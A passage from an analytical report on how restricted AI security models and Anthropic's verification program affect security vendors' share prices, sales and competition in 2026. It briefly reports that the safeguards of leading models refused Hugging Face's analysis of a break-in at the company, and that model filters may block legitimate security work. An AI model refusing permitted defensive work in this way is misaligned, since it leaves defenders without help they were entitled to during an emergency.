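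| Main weakness | The developer sells rival products | The developer can withdraw approval | Filters may block work, or the model may be months behind |

Large partners have the most alternatives. On 1 September CrowdStrike (2026) introduced SafeMind, a pair of its own security models, one that imitates attackers and one that defends against them, built on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. The software that runs them also works with other developers' models, so CrowdStrike can change suppliers without rebuilding the product.

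Smaller vendors need verification for a narrower reason. Cycode, which sells code security software, wanted access so it could confirm whether a vulnerability is exploitable in a particular application. A vendor without approval can still build a good scanner on a public model, but the model's filters will make it hard to prove to customers that a vulnerability is exploitable.

A vendor that relies on a public model may also find it unavailable in an emergency. In July the AI platform Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to analyze a break-in at the company, but their safeguards blocked the work. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that Hugging Face instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyze and contain the attack. An incident response firm without approval could easily have met the same refusals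 while working for a client.

Nvidia then formed an alliance with 36 other companies, including Microsoft, to share open models, data and defensive tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not join. Nvidia argues that defenders need tools they can inspect and run themselves so they don't depend on a single vendor. The argument has merit, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest in it because it sells the chips defenders would use to run those tools.

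Straight Arrow News reports that Chinese open-weight models are 60 to 90 percent cheaper to run than the American alternatives, and that the United States and China are both considering new restrictions. A vendor that switches to one of these models to avoid Anthropic's rules could therefore face government restrictions instead.

### What security shares did

Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, the first version of its scanner, on Friday, 20 February 2026. Security vendors' shares fell that day and again the following Monday. They also fell in March after a leak about Mythos, and in April after its official announcement.

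| Period | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Okta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Down almost 8 percent | Down 1.5 percent | Down more than 9 percent |
| 23 February | Down about 11 percent | Down 3 percent | Down about 6 percent |
| 8 to 10 April | Down 11 percent | Down about 12 percent | Not given |
| Year to 30 October | Up 114 percent | Up 99 percent | Up 141 percent |

The first day's figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall*, and the second day's come from CNA's *CrowdStrike, Datadog and other cybersecurity stocks slide after Anthropic's AI tool launch*. The two February falls together cost CrowdStrike's shareholders about 18 percent.

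The February selloff makes little sense as a judgment about products. Okta manages logins, which no code scanner replaces, yet its stock fell more on the first day than CrowdStrike's did. Barclays called the selloff "incongruent" and did not regard the scanner as competition for any company it covered. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at Robert W. Baird, told CNA that the scanner does not detect intrusions or stop attacks in progress. Investors had a better reason to sell GitLab and JFrog, which sell tools to programmers. Both stocks fell steeply, according to NDTV Profit's *One Blog Post, $10 Billion Wipeout* (2026).

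Other news was also pushing share prices down. Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare* notes that Palo Alto had cut its profit forecast that week. A software stock fund had already fallen 25 percent since January, compared with 0.2 percent for an S&P 500 fund.

XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) puts the March share price falls for CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Zscaler, a network security company, at about 6 percent on average. Its author doubted that a leak about a tool with unknown abilities could justify the falls.

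In April, early access to Mythos did not protect share prices. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto were launch partners of Project Glasswing. Boursorama's *Claude Mythos d'Anthropic fait plonger les acteurs de la cybersécurité* (2026) reports that Fortinet and Akamai, which were not launch partners, fell 8 percent and 20 percent. Investors seem to have feared that stronger attacks would expose weaknesses in traditional security tools, regardless of which vendors had the model.

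By autumn the losses had turned into large gains. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) tracks 13 of the largest listed security companies, which had gained 64.4 percent for the year by 2 November. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA Stocks Have Doubled This Year* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports a gain of almost 40 percent for a fund that covers the sector, against roughly 11 percent for the Nasdaq 100. The biggest companies may have gained the most, but the 13 companies and the fund are too different to confirm it.

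### What vendors sold

Vendors' sales did not fall as their share prices did. CrowdStrike's figures are the most useful because they cover both events. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the subscriptions customers hold on a given date.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth over a year earlier | Recurring revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $1.31 billion | 23 percent | Not given |
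| April 2026 | Not given | Not given | About $260 million |
| July 2026 | $1.47 billion | 26 percent | $333 million |
| October 2026 | $1.58 billion | 28 percent | $419 million |

CrowdStrike's recurring revenue rose from $5.25 billion to $6.26 billion between January and October, according to Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike Posts Double Beat In Q4, ARR Crosses $5 Billion* (2026) and *CrowdStrike Aktie*. The two later quarters account for $752 million of the increase, which leaves about $260 million for the April quarter. CrowdStrike had forecast about $250 million for that quarter, so business in the months around the two announcements went almost exactly to plan, and growth accelerated afterward.

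Demand had reportedly begun to rise by June, but BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026) describes a 7 percent drop in CrowdStrike's shares on 4 June, when the company's forecasts fell short of investors' high expectations.

In March, just after the February selloff, CrowdStrike forecast revenue of $5.87 to $5.93 billion for its full financial year. By late November, according to TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa*, it expected about $6.08 billion, 3 percent above the midpoint of the March range. So far, these forecasts don't support the February fear that Anthropic would take CrowdStrike's customers. But a 3 percent higher forecast can't explain why the share price more than doubled, which left investors paying roughly twice as much for each dollar of expected sales.

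Asianet Newsable's *Cybersecurity Stocks Pare Early-Week Gains* (2026) reports that a Bernstein analyst cut his ratings on Palo Alto, Okta and SentinelOne. He found demand improving in September but thought growth expectations were too high.

Palo Alto's revenue grew faster, by 34 percent in its fiscal fourth quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *PANW, CRWD, ZS Lead Nasdaq-100 Gains As Nvidia's AI Agent Safety Push* (2026). The company had agreed in 2025 to buy the login security company CyberArk, so acquisitions probably explain part of the growth.

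None of these figures show that access to restricted models raised a vendor's sales. The investment firm IO Fund attributes the rally mainly to AI-assisted attacks and to customers buying more products from fewer suppliers. It cites IBM data in which 85 percent of organizations planned to spend more on security after learning what the newest models could do. Alarm over Mythos may therefore have helped vendors more than access to the model did, and it may also have helped vendors without access.

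The large platforms' sales also don't show what happened to companies that make most of their money from scanning code. The February fear was most plausible for those companies, many of which are privately held and publish no accounts.

### What admission to a program proves

Smaller vendors use verification as advertising. ArmorCode (2026) announced on 28 July that Anthropic had accepted it into the Cyber Verification Program, and Cycode and Secure.com published similar announcements. Futurum Group's *Ridge Security's Entry into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls Ridge's admission a "technical moat" that most competitors can't obtain. According to a note at its end, a language model wrote the article and no editor reviewed it.

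The moat is shallow. Applications are free, and since October a freelancer can apply for the lowest tier. Admission is still evidence of something, but of less than the announcements imply:

| What a buyer might conclude | Does admission show it? |
|---|---|
| The vendor is a real business that does defensive work | Largely, since Anthropic reviews both |
| The vendor protects its own accounts | Partly, since Anthropic relies heavily on the vendor's attestation |
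| The product runs on a restricted model | No, since approval covers internal work, and before October the program covered only public models |
| The vendor may use the extra permissions for customers | No, since each product or service needs its own approval |
| The product finds more flaws or raises fewer false alarms | No |
| The approval is still valid | No, since Anthropic publishes no list of members |

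ArmorCode said it planned to use restricted access internally, to build and test the models behind its product, which sorts findings from other security tools. Customers might eventually get better rankings of which flaws to fix first, but ArmorCode would have to show that in its own tests.

*Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also concedes that verification doesn't prove that one product is better than another. Secure.com collected companies' public announcements of joining the program and found that most came from companies that rank security weaknesses or protect applications. Some vendors in the program may not have announced it, so the collection can't establish the full list of members.

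A buyer can ask which access tier the vendor has and when Anthropic approved it. A trial on the buyer's own code matters more than the answers, and it works equally well for a vendor that no AI developer has verified.

### Software that Mythos has checked

Restricted access may also hurt companies that don't sell security. Waters argued in April that software makers without the newest models were suddenly at a disadvantage, because customers would prefer a rival whose product was "Mythos-vetted". If two companies sell payroll software to hospitals and only one belongs to Project Glasswing, a hospital security officer who has read about Mythos might well choose that one, even if the other's code is just as good.

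Waters named no company that had lost a sale this way, and there seems to be no documented case. The lobbying that Axios reported in June shows that vendors and other organizations badly wanted the model. They may have wanted it to repair their products, reassure customers, or keep up with competitors that had it. Customers' behavior would be better evidence, but a lost sale is hard to trace to one cause.

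The argument was strongest between April and August, when a company outside Glasswing could not truthfully make the claim at any price. The handicap ended after four and a half months for companies that could pay for an Enterprise plan, when Claude Security moved to Mythos. A vendor could have lost a contract that came up for renewal in June, but most software contracts probably weren't up for renewal then.

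The label also proves little about the software. If a program has 20 serious flaws, a scan finds 15, and the maker repairs ten of those, ten remain, including five the scan missed. The maker can still say that Mythos checked the program. A hospital would learn more by asking when the last scan took place, which parts of the code it covered, and how many serious findings are still unfixed.

### What vendors have besides the model

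The best reason to doubt that AI developers will replace security companies is that a model is only part of what those companies sell. CrowdStrike trains SafeMind on records from its sensors on customers' machines, events labeled by its analysts, and 15 years of responding to break-ins. Anthropic can read a customer's code, but it doesn't have those records. CrowdStrike's staff can also remove an intruder at night, which a code scanner doesn't do.

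CrowdStrike says SafeMind detects 29 percent more than leading models and cuts the cost of detection and repair by 99 percent. These figures come from CrowdStrike's own tests, which nobody outside the company seems to have repeated. If the cost figure is even roughly right, dependence on Anthropic or OpenAI is a much smaller problem for CrowdStrike than for a startup.

CrowdStrike is also buying more data. On 23 November it agreed to acquire Zscaler for $43.9 billion in shares. Zscaler's network handles more than 750 billion transactions a day, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9 billion* (2026), and CrowdStrike plans to train its models on records from both companies. Earlier that month it had agreed to buy Dreadnode, which automates security tests of AI systems, and Fiddler, which monitors them. The Wall Street Journal reported prices of $95 million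 and $400 million, according to TechCentral.ie's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9bn amid turbulent threat environment*.

Smaller vendors can switch models too, but it takes work. In Airbnb's test, the same review software caught three times as many flawed code changes with GPT-5.5 as with Claude Opus 4.7. A vendor that changes models therefore has to rewrite its instructions and test the product again. If it also needs a restricted model from the new supplier, it has to apply to that supplier for access.

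A vendor that sells only a code scanner is in the weakest position. It has no intrusion records or response staff, and Yang and colleagues found that the software around a model does not always help. Its scanner has to find flaws better than its supplier's scanner, or cost less.

Small vendors also face pressure unrelated to model access, as large vendors sell customers more of their products. Palo Alto has offered customers steep incentives to leave their old contracts and buy everything from it, according to TechCentral.ie. By October, 51 percent of CrowdStrike's subscription customers used six or more of its products. A hospital that wants fewer suppliers may drop a specialist even if its product works well.

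### Competition authorities

No competition authority seems to have publicly examined how AI developers choose which security vendors get restricted models. The closest parallel is CrowdStrike's acquisition of Zscaler, which needs regulatory clearance and is expected to close between August 2027 and January 2028. The Paypers' *CrowdStrike to buy Zscaler in all-stock deal* quotes Axel Rudolph of the trading company IG Group, who thinks the deal's size could draw scrutiny. He expects that scrutiny to focus on how much the two businesses overlap and whether customers would have fewer alternatives.

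CrowdStrike's shares fell almost 12 percent after the announcement. Zscaler's rose but stayed below the value of the offer, partly because investors had doubts about the regulatory review.

An authority examining model access would have to distinguish refusals made for safety from those made for commercial reasons. A developer may refuse a vendor because it can't confirm who the vendor's customers are or because the vendor competes with its scanner, and outsiders couldn't tell which. Favoritism is easier to detect at Anthropic, which publishes its conditions and review times, than in OpenAI's partner network. The best evidence would be in the developers' own records, where an authority could check whether companies that compete with Claude Security wait longer for approval than similar applicants that don't.
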